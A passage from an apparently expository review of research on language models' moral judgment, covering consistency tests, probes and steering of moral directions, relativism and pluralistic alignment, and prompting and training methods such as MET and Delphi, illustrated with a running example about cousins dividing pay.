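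MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, describes further evidence of inconsistency. In one experiment with 1,730 dilemmas, even advanced models gave the same verdict only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the wording changed. In another, GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers to a moral questionnaire explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their verdicts on concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. Stated values were therefore a poor guide to people's verdicts too, though a better one than for these models.

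### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models for their verdicts and their reasons. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, which relies on crowdworkers, and three people judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. Two people judging the same item agreed about 88 per cent of the time.

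In one item, a driver at a toll booth claims to be exempt from paying cash because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the toll, while every model classed it as morally wrong. The models' answers reflected the theft but did not address whether it was relevant to the toll.

The same difference appeared across the 100 items about duties and excuses. When judging an excuse, people most often gave irrelevance as their reason (38 per cent), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The moral principle people cited most often was keeping promises. Models cited it much less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice.

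This difference matters for trust, because a broken promise wrongs someone who relied on it, even if nobody is hurt or insulted. Suppose a man has not repaid a loan from his sister by the day he promised. A model that treats this as disrespect may advise him to apologise politely, but his sister needs to know whether she can believe his next promise.

People and models also differed over what someone deserves. In another item, a seller thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people saw a fair return for good service, while the models required a more formal entitlement.

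But people also differ from one another in the principles they cite. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of principles by dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If one person cites harm and promises and another cites harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The table shows the average overlaps.

| Items | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
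|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

A person's grounds therefore overlap with a model's almost as much as with another person's. The leading models resemble one another much more closely, so using several may add little variety. The study had only five judges, all from a broadly Central European background, and judges from elsewhere might have been closer to the models or further from them.

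Other researchers grade a model's reasoning directly. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a benchmark that assesses how models reason about moral cases, rather than only which outcome they choose. According to MINT Research, models met 77.5 per cent of the benchmark's criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those for logical reasoning. A model can therefore give harmless advice without a sound argument for it.

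### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers can also work out what a model relies on by watching how its choices change, without asking for its reasons. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) describes how Hadi Hosseini of Penn State and colleagues did this for a study presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026. They gave several chatbots pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney but differed in traits such as age, health, number of dependents and drinking habits. The team then compared the chatbots' choices with those hundreds of people had made in earlier experiments.

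Hosseini says that chatbots often relied mostly on one trait, such as a patient's drinking, while people balanced several. But a group can look balanced even if each member cares mostly about one thing. If half always favour the younger patient and the other half always favour the one with more children, their combined choices will give weight to both age and number of children. A fairer test would compare the model with individual people as well as with the group.

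When the team offered the option of flipping a coin, people often took it and the chatbots almost never did. Hosseini suggests that people may do so to avoid responsibility for the choice, which is not necessarily a sign of better moral understanding. But flipping a coin can also be fair. If two patients have equally strong claims, it gives them an equal chance, whereas a confident choice favours one for no good reason. To test whether a model understands this, a researcher could start with two patients in the same condition and then make one steadily sicker. If need is the standard, a competent model should accept the coin at first and prefer the sicker patient later.

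### Looking inside a model

A model's explanation of a verdict may not describe how the model reached it. In research that MINT Research cites, models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. For this reason, some researchers also study models' internal workings.

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that tests whether these numbers contain a particular kind of information. To build a probe for fairness, researchers collect the activations for sentences about fairness and for similar neutral sentences, then find the formula's weights that best separate the two groups.

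Suppose the model's activations for each text are just two numbers, and the probe doubles the first and subtracts the second. A text with the numbers 3 and 1 scores 5, so the probe classes it as about fairness. A text with 1 and 4 scores −2, so the probe classes it as neutral. The weights, 2 and −1, define a "fairness direction" in the space of the model's activations.

Steering means adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding the direction (2, −1) twice to the text with activations (1, 4) gives (5, 2), which scores 8. If the model's answers then show more concern for fairness, the direction can affect its behaviour.

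A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that helps researchers see what a direction consists of. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of those features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for five moral concerns in 14 models. They found a direction for each concern by comparing average activations for different kinds of scenario, then tested the directions on human-labelled Reddit posts. In all seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the rest. In the weakest cases, a randomly chosen relevant post might score higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one only a little over 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per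 cent by chance. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others, but did not create them.

Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found that concern for care divided into narrower features, such as physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering shifted the model's answers to the MFQ-2 questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The researchers also found related shifts in answers about politics and general values.

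However, most of the steering evidence comes from questionnaire answers. A model steered towards fairness might agree more strongly that the world should be fair but still overlook the middle cousin's complaint. The study also uses a single direction for fairness, so it does not distinguish equal shares from shares in proportion to work.

### What a "fairness" direction proves

Orion Reblitz-Richardson examined how six such directions relate to one another in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. He trained a probe for each concern on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, written by another language model. He used three small models trained only to predict text.

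He compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average between moral concerns was about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, it was 0.013, almost a right angle. The models therefore represented fairness as distinct from care, loyalty and the other concerns, but all the moral directions had something in common.

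This is evidence against the idea that a model has only one general signal for "something moral is going on". But the directions may share something emotional rather than moral, because moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Testing emotional sentences that raise no moral issue, such as one about missing a dead pet, would separate the two, but Reblitz-Richardson did not do this.

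It is also unclear how well the probe captures fairness in general. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the directions using short stories that other researchers had written and checked with survey respondents. In one of the models, the new fairness direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the original. Random directions in a model of that size would usually be within about 0.02 of zero, so this is well above chance, but it is far below 1, the value for identical directions. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because there were only five stories for each concern, but a probe built from one set of examples may miss much of what makes another set about fairness.

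A good probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because the activations might contain enough to identify an unfair division even if the model's verdict depends on something else. Steering is stronger evidence because it shows that changing the activations along the fairness direction can change an answer, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes. A researcher could test this by removing the direction and checking whether the model's verdicts on the cousins stop depending on the days they worked, while its arithmetic and understanding of the story remain intact.

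We also cannot tell from a direction whose idea of fairness it represents. A probe trained only on stories with equal shares may recognise only equality, so a researcher could test it on a story in which everyone accepts unequal pay for unequal work. The supper story without its moral words, paired with the control version about the film, would be a harder test. A probe that reacts the same way to both versions has probably learned to recognise the remark or the family tension rather than the unfairness.

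### Imitation or understanding

A sceptic can argue that all these results are compatible with statistical imitation. A system that predicts text well has to track which words and verdicts go together, so we would expect it to develop a fairness direction. It would also learn to give good definitions, because people have written many of them. On this view, the failures are more revealing than the successes, since someone who understands a concept should not change a verdict because of a label.

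One reply is that we cannot see understanding directly in people either. We say a child understands "fair" when she uses the word consistently, applies it to new cases and can give sensible reasons. If a model does the same, it seems arbitrary to demand more of it just because we know how it works. People are also inconsistent. Their questionnaire answers poorly predict their verdicts, and two people often give different reasons for the same verdict.

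Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about keystones weakens this reply but does not defeat it. A few correct answers are good evidence that a child understands, because we know how children usually go wrong. We know much less about how models go wrong, so we need more evidence from them, including from unusual cases. For the same reason, a sceptic should not dismiss a model after one strange mistake, which is informative but may reveal a local fault rather than a complete lack of understanding. McDowell's argument also suggests that models will have the most trouble with unfamiliar cases.

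The two views therefore predict different results:

| Test | Result that favours imitation | Result that favours understanding |
|---|---|---|
| New and unusual cases | Accuracy falls sharply as cases become less like published ones | Accuracy holds up about as well as people's |
| Replaceable parts | Verdicts follow names, labels and wording | Verdicts follow the relevant facts |
| Defining and then applying a rule | Good definitions, erratic use | Few errors, mostly of kinds that people also make |
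| Stated grounds | The grounds change with the format of the question | The grounds predict the model's verdict on the next case |
| Removing a fairness direction | Verdicts barely change, or everything gets worse | Verdicts stop responding to unfairness, but other abilities remain |

A model may well show a mixture of these results. It might understand paying people according to their contribution well enough to handle strange cases, but only imitate what people write about betrayal. May does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. A tester can examine one concept and one kind of situation at a time, without having to settle the question for morality as a whole.

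Even if a model correctly judges all of 60 new cases, its true error rate on cases of that kind could be nearly 5 per cent, because a model with that error rate would get all 60 right about one time in 20. If the tester wrote all 60 about cousins and building jobs, the result would be weak evidence of how the model would judge a broken promise between friends.

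## Deciding whose standard the model should apply

A tester who changes the eldest cousin's age has to choose a standard before marking a model's answer, and a designer has to make the same choice for users. Suppose the middle cousin writes to a chatbot after the supper:

> I worked five days on a job and my cousin worked one. He gave us all 300 each, and he'd decided it before I sat down. Was that fair?

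The designer could learn from good surveys how many people in the user's country would say yes. But the surveys could not settle what the chatbot should say, because the majority may be wrong, or may be right about most families but not about hers. The designer also can't put the decision off until after training, because somebody has to decide which answers are good in order to train the model.

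### Relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that their disagreements are much more significant than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. If metaethical relativism is right, "the equal split was unfair" could be true in one village and false in another.

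The first claim does not establish the second. A sceptic could take the same disagreements as a sign that nobody knows what is right, and other philosophers could say that one side is mistaken. Some disagreements may also be shallower than they look. Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism* that societies in different conditions may apply the same values differently. For example, a village without health insurance might put the youngest cousin's medical debt first, while people elsewhere who care just as much about illness might leave it to an insurer. Relativists reply that this can't explain some disputes, such as whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person to save a hundred.

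The best argument for relativism is that some disputes seem impossible to settle with facts or arguments. The cousins agree on who worked which days and who was paid what. If neither side has made a mistake, it is hard to say what would make one of them right, except a standard the other doesn't accept. Relativism has obvious appeal for a company whose model answers people all over the world, because the alternative may be to apply the company's own standards everywhere.

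But a relativist designer still has to decide which group's standards to use. The middle cousin belongs to a family, a trade, a country and perhaps a religion. Her relatives may let the eldest decide, while other builders count the days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there appears to be no objective way to divide the world into the groups to which moral truth is relative. Relativists also disagree over whether to apply the standards of the person judging or of the people being judged, which matters if a friend abroad asks about the cousins.

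A poll might give the wrong answer even if relativism is true, because people can be mistaken about what the basic standards of their own moral code imply. If the family's most basic rule is that nobody's work goes unrewarded, relatives who side with the eldest may be misapplying their own code.

Relativism does not imply that a model should always respect local standards. "People ought to be tolerant" is a moral judgment, so on a relativist view it may be true in some societies and false in others. A designer who wants the model to be tolerant everywhere needs a reason other than relativism.

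### Whether the two sides disagree

Relativism can also imply that people who seem to disagree do not. If the middle cousin means "unfair by builders' standards" and the eldest means "fair by our family's standards", both may be right, like two people in different cities who report different weather.

Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that moral words do not work like this. Their thought experiment adapts Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where people call the liquid in their lakes "water" although it is a different chemical from ours. The Twin Earth word refers to a different substance, so someone there who says "water isn't H₂O" is not contradicting us.

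Horgan and Timmons imagine a society of Martians with institutions and moral words much like ours. Suppose that, after ideal reflection, all humans would settle on a theory that judges acts by their consequences, and all Martians on one based on duties. If "right" worked like "water", it would refer to one property on Earth and another on Mars, so humans and Martians could not contradict each other about what is right. Horgan and Timmons find this implausible, because humans and Martians who met, traded and learned each other's languages would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. In other papers they set a very similar story on a planet called Moral Twin Earth.

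Horgan and Timmons call a form of relativism "chauvinistic" if it ties a word's meaning so tightly to one group's usage that real disagreements disappear. They give the example of Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, both careful philosophers, who disagreed about whether governments may spend money on welfare. Horgan and Timmons think the two probably had different basic moral standards, but that it would be odd to conclude they were speaking different languages.

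The argument relies on intuitions about an invented case, and philosophers have challenged it in two ways. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who accept that the two communities do not disagree, even if our intuitions suggest they do. *Moore on Twin Earth* objects that the story leaves out too much, and that once we fill in the details, the other community either agrees with us or is not making moral judgments at all.

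A model can help the cousins without settling this. If the eldest's word for "fair" is closer in meaning to "lawful", the model should point out the misunderstanding. But paying by the day would move 200 from him to her, and only one of them can have that money. Telling them that each is right by their own standards would not resolve that conflict.

### Universalism

Universalists hold that at least some moral standards apply to everyone, whether or not their society accepts them. This view explains more easily than simple relativism why people criticise their own societies and sometimes decide that another society's values are better, and why most people regard the abolition of slavery in the United States as progress and not just change. Relativists can reply that opponents of slavery drew on values Americans already held, but it isn't obvious that every case of moral progress works like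 that.

Universalism allows different verdicts in different places. A universal principle such as "don't disappoint expectations you have encouraged" would favour equal shares in a family that has always divided money equally, and pay by days worked in one that has always paid that way.

Finding the right universal standard is difficult because universalists disagree among themselves, and designers may easily mistake their own outlook for everyone's. Models already answer values surveys more like secular Westerners than like most of the world, so a designer who keeps whatever seems neutral may be keeping secular Western values.

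Some philosophers combine the two positions. Wong argues that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature and the need for cooperation limit which ones can be. Any adequate morality, for instance, must include some form of reciprocity, or returning good for good. Martha Nussbaum starts from experiences that all people share, including having to distribute resources, but allows that there may be more than one correct account of how to distribute them well. Under either view, it would probably be wrong to pay the middle cousin nothing for a week's work, but neither view determines whether she should have received 300 or 500.

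### Thin and thick morality

Michael Walzer reaches a similar combination by starting from local life. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that the just way to distribute a good depends on its "social meaning", or what the good means to the people who share it. The cousins may be arguing about what kind of money the 900 is. Days worked seem relevant if it is wages, and the debt seems relevant if it is the family's income. *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (2018) also argues that standards of justice are rooted in local cultures, and adds that misjudging another society's requirements can do people real harm.

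*Society against societies* quotes Walzer's claim that a society is just if its members live in a way faithful to their shared understandings. Taken alone, this view has the uncomfortable consequence that nobody could criticise a caste society for failing to meet egalitarian ideals its members do not hold.

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer describes a minimal morality that recurs within different local moralities. He calls it "thin" because many societies share it, which is not what "thin" means in "thin concept". According to *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review in Law & Liberty, this minimal morality includes objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor. Walzer's example is a 1989 march in Prague where demonstrators carried signs calling for "justice". *The Dangers of Walzer*, a student essay, quotes his explanation that they wanted, among other things,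 an end to arbitrary arrests. Foreigners could support that demand without sharing the marchers' views on how to fund hospitals.

Thin morality gives a model a firm basis for some judgments. For example, the model could condemn the eldest for beating the middle cousin into accepting the split. But thin morality gives much less guidance on an ordinary quarrel over equal shares, which users are more likely to need help with.

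### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asks how citizens with different religions and philosophies can live under the same basic institutions. His answer is an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same political principles for different reasons. A believer may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while a sceptic may support it because he thinks nobody can be certain about religion. This is more than a truce, because both would keep supporting the principle even if they became powerful enough to abandon it.

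Rawls had constitutions in mind, but his idea might also help the cousins. All three might agree, for different reasons, to settle the shares before the next job. The eldest would avoid arguments at supper, the middle cousin would get a say, and the youngest would know how much of his debt he could repay. They would still have to divide the present 900. This approach also depends on whom we count as reasonable, since Rawls does not expect every doctrine to join the consensus.

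In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argues that people can identify injustices without first agreeing on what perfect justice would be. We can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. In the same way, people with different theories of justice may all rank one arrangement above another.

Suppose the eldest had kept 700 and given the others 100 each. This is worse than a split of 450, 225 and 225 by all four rules the cousins might use. It is further from equal shares, pays the two main workers less, leaves the youngest with less towards his debt and gives the eldest more than the half that his rank would earn him. A model could say that this split is worse without choosing a rule. But the rules rank 300 each and payment by the day differently, so the comparison can't settle the choice between those two, which is where the middle cousin wants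 an answer. Sen also worries that people who share a prejudice will agree too easily, and recommends listening to outsiders.

### People whom a standard harms

Suppose most of the family accepts the rule that the eldest decides. A model that defers to the family will tell the middle cousin that he was entitled to decide, although she lost by his decision. The rule may also reflect who had power when the family settled on it. If the younger women went along because they needed the work, their agreement was prudent, but it doesn't give the rule much authority.

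Susan Moller Okin objected to Walzer in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the supposedly shared understandings of an unequal society may be those of its dominant group. Walzer recalls the dispute in *Feminism and Me*, published in *Dissent*. If a society defines political and professional work as men's, its critics seem to have no shared understanding to appeal to. He replied that the excluded women presumably did not share that definition, so it belonged to the dominant group and not to the whole society. A critic from within the society could use the women's own views against that definition.

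This is a good reply when somebody has recorded what the women think. A language model can draw on their views only if they appear in its training text or in what the user tells it, and people with little power often leave few written records. Survey averages and pooled labels can also hide their views, so a designer should look separately at the answers of women, younger relatives and others whom the rule disadvantages.

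Okin later extended her criticism to group rights for cultural minorities, and suggested that younger women who had not been co-opted should take part in negotiations about those rights. Bhabha objects in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that Okin overlooks long-standing debates among minority intellectuals and activists, and that liberalism is not a foreign value for many post-colonial peoples. A model would make a similar mistake if it told the middle cousin that wanting an equal say was a Western idea, since her aunts may have been arguing about it for decades.

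Part of this dispute is about facts, so designers can gather evidence on it. Will Kymlicka defends cultural rights as part of liberalism but would also criticise groups that restrict their members' freedom. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, therefore describes Kymlicka's disagreement with Okin as less philosophical than empirical, since it depends on how often cultural rights conflict with women's rights and how serious the conflicts are.

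They can also adopt a minimum standard that others have negotiated. Santa Clara University's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* quotes the programme of action from the 1995 women's conference in Beijing. The programme treats national and religious differences as significant but makes it the duty of states to protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. Such a text would help a model respond to a forced marriage, but it offers little guidance on how cousins should share 900.

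One argument for caution is that the middle cousin may need the eldest's next contract, and she knows better than a chatbot what she would lose from a row. That is a reason for the model not to push her into one, but it doesn't justify telling her that the split was fair.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could reflect people's differing values.

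- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully follows an outlook that somebody specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a particular value.
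- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

The philosophical positions lead to different designs.

| Position | Design it suggests |
|---|---|
| Relativism | Follow the outlook of the relevant group |
| Universalism | Allow only outlooks that meet a universal standard |
| Thin and thick morality | Follow the local outlook, subject to a shared minimum |
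| Overlapping consensus | Present the range of views, then look for a step they can all support |
| Sen's comparisons | Present the range of views, then rule out options that they all rank lower |

None of them leads naturally to distributional pluralism, because an opinion is not more right when more people hold it.

An Overton-pluralist model might answer the middle cousin like this:

> People would judge this differently. Some would say equal shares suit a family job. Others would pay by the day, which would give you 500. Some would cover your cousin's medical debt first, and some families let the eldest decide and take more. Many would also say he should have asked you, whatever the split.

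This is informative, but she may reply that she already knew it and wanted help. It can also create false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models struggle to do so. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. If a designer includes only answers that at least 10 people in 100 give, and just six say that everyone who worked should vote, the model will leave that view out, even though those six may be the people most like the middle cousin.

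A steerable model needs an outlook to follow. If she asks how her older relatives would see it, it might say:

> By the standard you describe, the eldest was entitled to decide, and equal shares were generous. They would probably expect you to raise any complaint with him in private.

Without the first few words, the model would be endorsing the standard instead of attributing it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation, or fitting a model to one user's values, as a form of steering. Personalisation is particularly risky in a dispute. The eldest could ask the same model to follow an outlook on which he deserves 450, and each cousin would then have the model's support for their own claim.

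Steering can also reduce a group to a stereotype, especially a group as broad as "Asian families". And a model may give the expected answers without following the intended outlook. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one of the areas it tested, models with similarly accurate outputs differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's policy.

For a distributionally pluralistic model, suppose that 55 per cent of the chosen population would call the split unfair and 45 per cent would call it fair. In 55 conversations out of 100 the model would say:

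> Yes, that was unfair. You did most of the work.

In the other 45 it would tell her the split was fair. If she asked twice, she would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting contradictory answers (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). This makes sense for a researcher simulating a survey, but not for someone who wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and that it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

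A designer can combine these forms. For personal advice, a sensible default is for the model to present the main views, indicate how much support each has, and ask about facts that could decide the matter, such as whether the cousins had agreed on anything beforehand. The model can follow a particular outlook when the user asks for one, provided it says whose outlook it is and keeps to a published minimum. If the middle cousin then asks for the model's own opinion, it could say that the eldest should have consulted her, give its reasons and admit that some families would disagree.

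### The view from everywhere

A model might avoid having to choose a standard if it could be impartial. Rawls's best-known device for impartiality is the original position, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, sex, talents or religion. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model could reach a similar standpoint by accumulating descriptions of many identities rather than removing them as Rawls does. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere".

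The idea has some appeal because a model gets none of the 900 and will not be at the next supper. It can also set out the arguments of an eldest cousin and a youngest one without having grown up as either. Critics of Rawls say that people cannot really forget who they are, but a model has no single life story to forget.

However, a model with no interests differs from Rawls's choosers, who care a great deal about what they will get but don't know which interests are theirs. They protect the worst-off because they might turn out to be among them. A model that loses nothing under any division doesn't have that reason to be careful.

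Neuman is cautious about the claim. A model's answers might look impartial because it ignores identity, because it averages the opinions in its training text, because it repeats the views of educated English-speaking professionals, or because later training rewarded inclusive language. We cannot tell which from the wording alone. Neuman proposes testing models on invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and checking whether decisions change when familiar labels replace the invented names but everyone's circumstances stay the same. The draft describes these experiments but reports no results, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis.

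Training text also does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues at Meta, 2023) reports that 89.7 per cent of the model's training text was in English and that no other identified language reached 0.2 per cent. Many developers have since added more languages, but language is only part of the problem. As Neuman acknowledges, wealthier and better-educated people produce more documents, and marginalised groups often appear in descriptions written by outsiders. A minority view with a strong written tradition may also shape a model more than a common view that few people have written down.

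Suppose, as in the labelling example, that 80 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another call the cousins' split unfair. If the first group wrote nine-tenths of the text, a model that averaged the text would produce a figure of 75 per cent. Weighting the groups equally gives 55 per cent. Weighting them by population gives 40 per cent if the second group is four times as large. The majority view of "everywhere" therefore depends on the weights. Somebody has to choose them, and Neuman calls reweighting a model "itself an act of political philosophy".

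Neuman would therefore give models only an advisory role and let the people affected correct how a model represents them. The middle cousin, for example, could tell the chatbot that in her family the person who did the work has always had the first say.

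## Improving a model by prompting and training

Once designers have chosen a standard, they can try to get the model to apply it by prompting, which changes what the model reads before it answers, or by further training, which changes the model itself. Prompting takes few resources and is easy to undo. Training takes data, computing power and a way of deciding which answers to reinforce, and a mistake in that decision can affect every later conversation.

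### Prompting with a culture, a norm or examples

The simplest method is a country prompt, or a narrower version such as "Answer as most people in rural Egypt would". It needs no data and often reduces bias, as the evaluation across 107 countries found. However, it gives the model no new information, so a model that has learned something false about rural Egypt will use it in its answers.

A prompt can also supply the missing information. The middle cousin could write, "In our family, whoever did the work has first say," or a designer could include a few sample disputes with good replies. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched American crowdworkers' moral judgments 60.2 per cent of the time without examples in the prompt and 82.8 per cent with them.

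But examples can also give a model habits that nobody intended. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, on everyday requests for advice. In 45.3 per cent of cases it sided with whoever was telling the story, even when the same quarrel was told from the other side. Four carefully chosen examples reduced this to 26.8 per cent, while four arbitrary ones did not help. But the chosen examples also raised the share of cases in which the model accepted the user's framing of the problem, from 5.2 to 29.0 per cent. If the eldest asked how to calm down his greedy cousin, such a model might give him tips without questioning "greedy".

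### Prompting with moral theory

*MET*, a method published in July 2026, asks the model to pick the moral "grounds" most relevant to a situation, then use them to reason in the user's language. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 37 grounds with the help of the philosopher Peter Railton, a co-author. The list includes ethical theories such as care ethics, sources of authority such as institutions or relationships, and ways of handling conflict or uncertainty.

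The team tested MET on long, high-stakes situations in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A model adapted the English originals to each culture, so that Amazon might become the Korean company Naver, and native speakers corrected the results. Each situation comes with descriptions of characters whose values determine whether the right answer is yes, no or ambiguous. In one, a fire chief in Oregon let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down, and thought he could have some too. The character whose values apply believes in strict public ethics but also in forgiving honest mistakes, so whether to punish the chief is ambiguous. An untrained model selected ten grounds but mentioned only two, both about upholding standards, and said the chief should be punished.

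Because the models often ignored grounds they had selected, the team added a training stage and called the result MET-D. A larger model wrote 2,500 character descriptions for each language. The model being trained reasoned about these descriptions, and the team then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The table shows macro-F1 scores averaged over this test and two others. Macro-F1 gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, and a perfect score is 100.

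| Model | Neither | MET (prompting only) | MET-D (with training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3 | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.1 | 50.6 | 54.7 |

Prompting alone made two of the three models worse. With training, all three improved on average, but most of the gain seems to come from the training rather than the theories. On the six-language test, Qwen3-4B rose from 58.8 to 61.4 with training alone, and to 62.8 with training and grounds. The untrained model had to reason in the user's language for this comparison, which lowered its score. Against an untrained model that could reason in any language, the gain was only about 2 points. Still, a Korean user can read the trained model's reasoning, which is useful in itself.

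It is less clear that MET-D makes a model better informed about cultures. The correct answers depend on a character's values, not on what people in Korea or Malaysia would say, so the test mainly measures whether a model can follow stated values. Lee and colleagues find that different grounds help in different languages. In Korean and Chinese, for example, treating morality as a matter of mutual agreement helped, which they connect with Confucian ideas of obligation. But training in Chinese improved the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Korean and Hindi, which have similar word order but less culture in common, improved each other by 2.1 points, so the model may have learned more about handling these languages than about the societies that speak them.

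Human checkers also found that the trained model used more of the grounds it had selected, with the share in English rising from 52 to 61 per cent. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the model sometimes mentioned two conflicting grounds without weighing them against each other.

### Training on judgements: Delphi

A more direct method is to collect people's verdicts and train a model to predict them. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did this with Delphi, which they first described in 2021 and released as a public online demo. They published their full account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

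Delphi reads a short description such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and replies "it's bad". It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments, mainly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Its developers converted four existing datasets into questions and answers and used them to train a model that already had some common-sense knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues based their framework on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which was to present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments. They give two reasons for starting from cases rather than rules. The first is that rules can conflict, as when a lie would spare somebody's feelings, and a computer has no reliable way to decide which one to follow. The second is that drawing on many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values, although they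 accept that some of their choices were bound to reflect those values.

On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5 per cent of the time, but it had not been trained to imitate these crowdworkers. Delphi's output also changed with morally relevant details. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The team wrote 259 situations of this kind, and whenever a detail shifted people's judgments in one direction, Delphi's output shifted the same way.

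Delphi's failures came from the same source as its successes. To look for prejudice, the team asked Delphi whether members of 213 groups had each of 38 rights, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delphi denied the right in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, but in about 6 per cent of those about social and economic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the team changed the wording to say that people "should have" the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi had apparently learned both how society treats poor people and how Americans think it ought to treat them, and a small change in wording determined which of these its answers reflected.

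Delphi applied American standards where they did not belong. It correctly classified a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

Other critics object to predicting moral labels at all. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite Talat and others, who call it a category error because it obscures differences in values and leaves out deliberation, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion. The bear examples partly answer the objection about deliberation, since Delphi changed its verdict when the facts changed. But it could not identify which fact had mattered or request one that was missing. The objection about values is harder to answer, because one verdict per situation hides disagreement, as pooled labels do.

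Jiang and colleagues accept much of the criticism and say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions. They also tried two ways to improve it, inspired by Rawls's later view that principles and judgments about cases should correct each other. For the first, they collected new judgments on about 78,000 questions from the public demo, many about race, gender and other identities. This cut the error rate on human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

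The second repair combined Delphi with written rules such as "do not kill". The system breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on each part from Delphi and the rules, and then looks for the overall judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi had judged "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but the combined system judged it negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on loaded questions like this and fell by 2.0 on ordinary ones.

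### Training on surveys and debates

Delphi learned from a single, mostly American source of judgments. In 2024, two projects led by Cheng Li tried to cover more cultures. CultureLLM trained models on material based on cultural surveys, and CulturePark produced training data from debates between AI agents. Both approaches have risks. A survey teaches a model what is typical of a country, and if one model plays both the Egyptian and the Swede in a debate, the debate can contain only what the model has already learned about Egyptians and Swedes.

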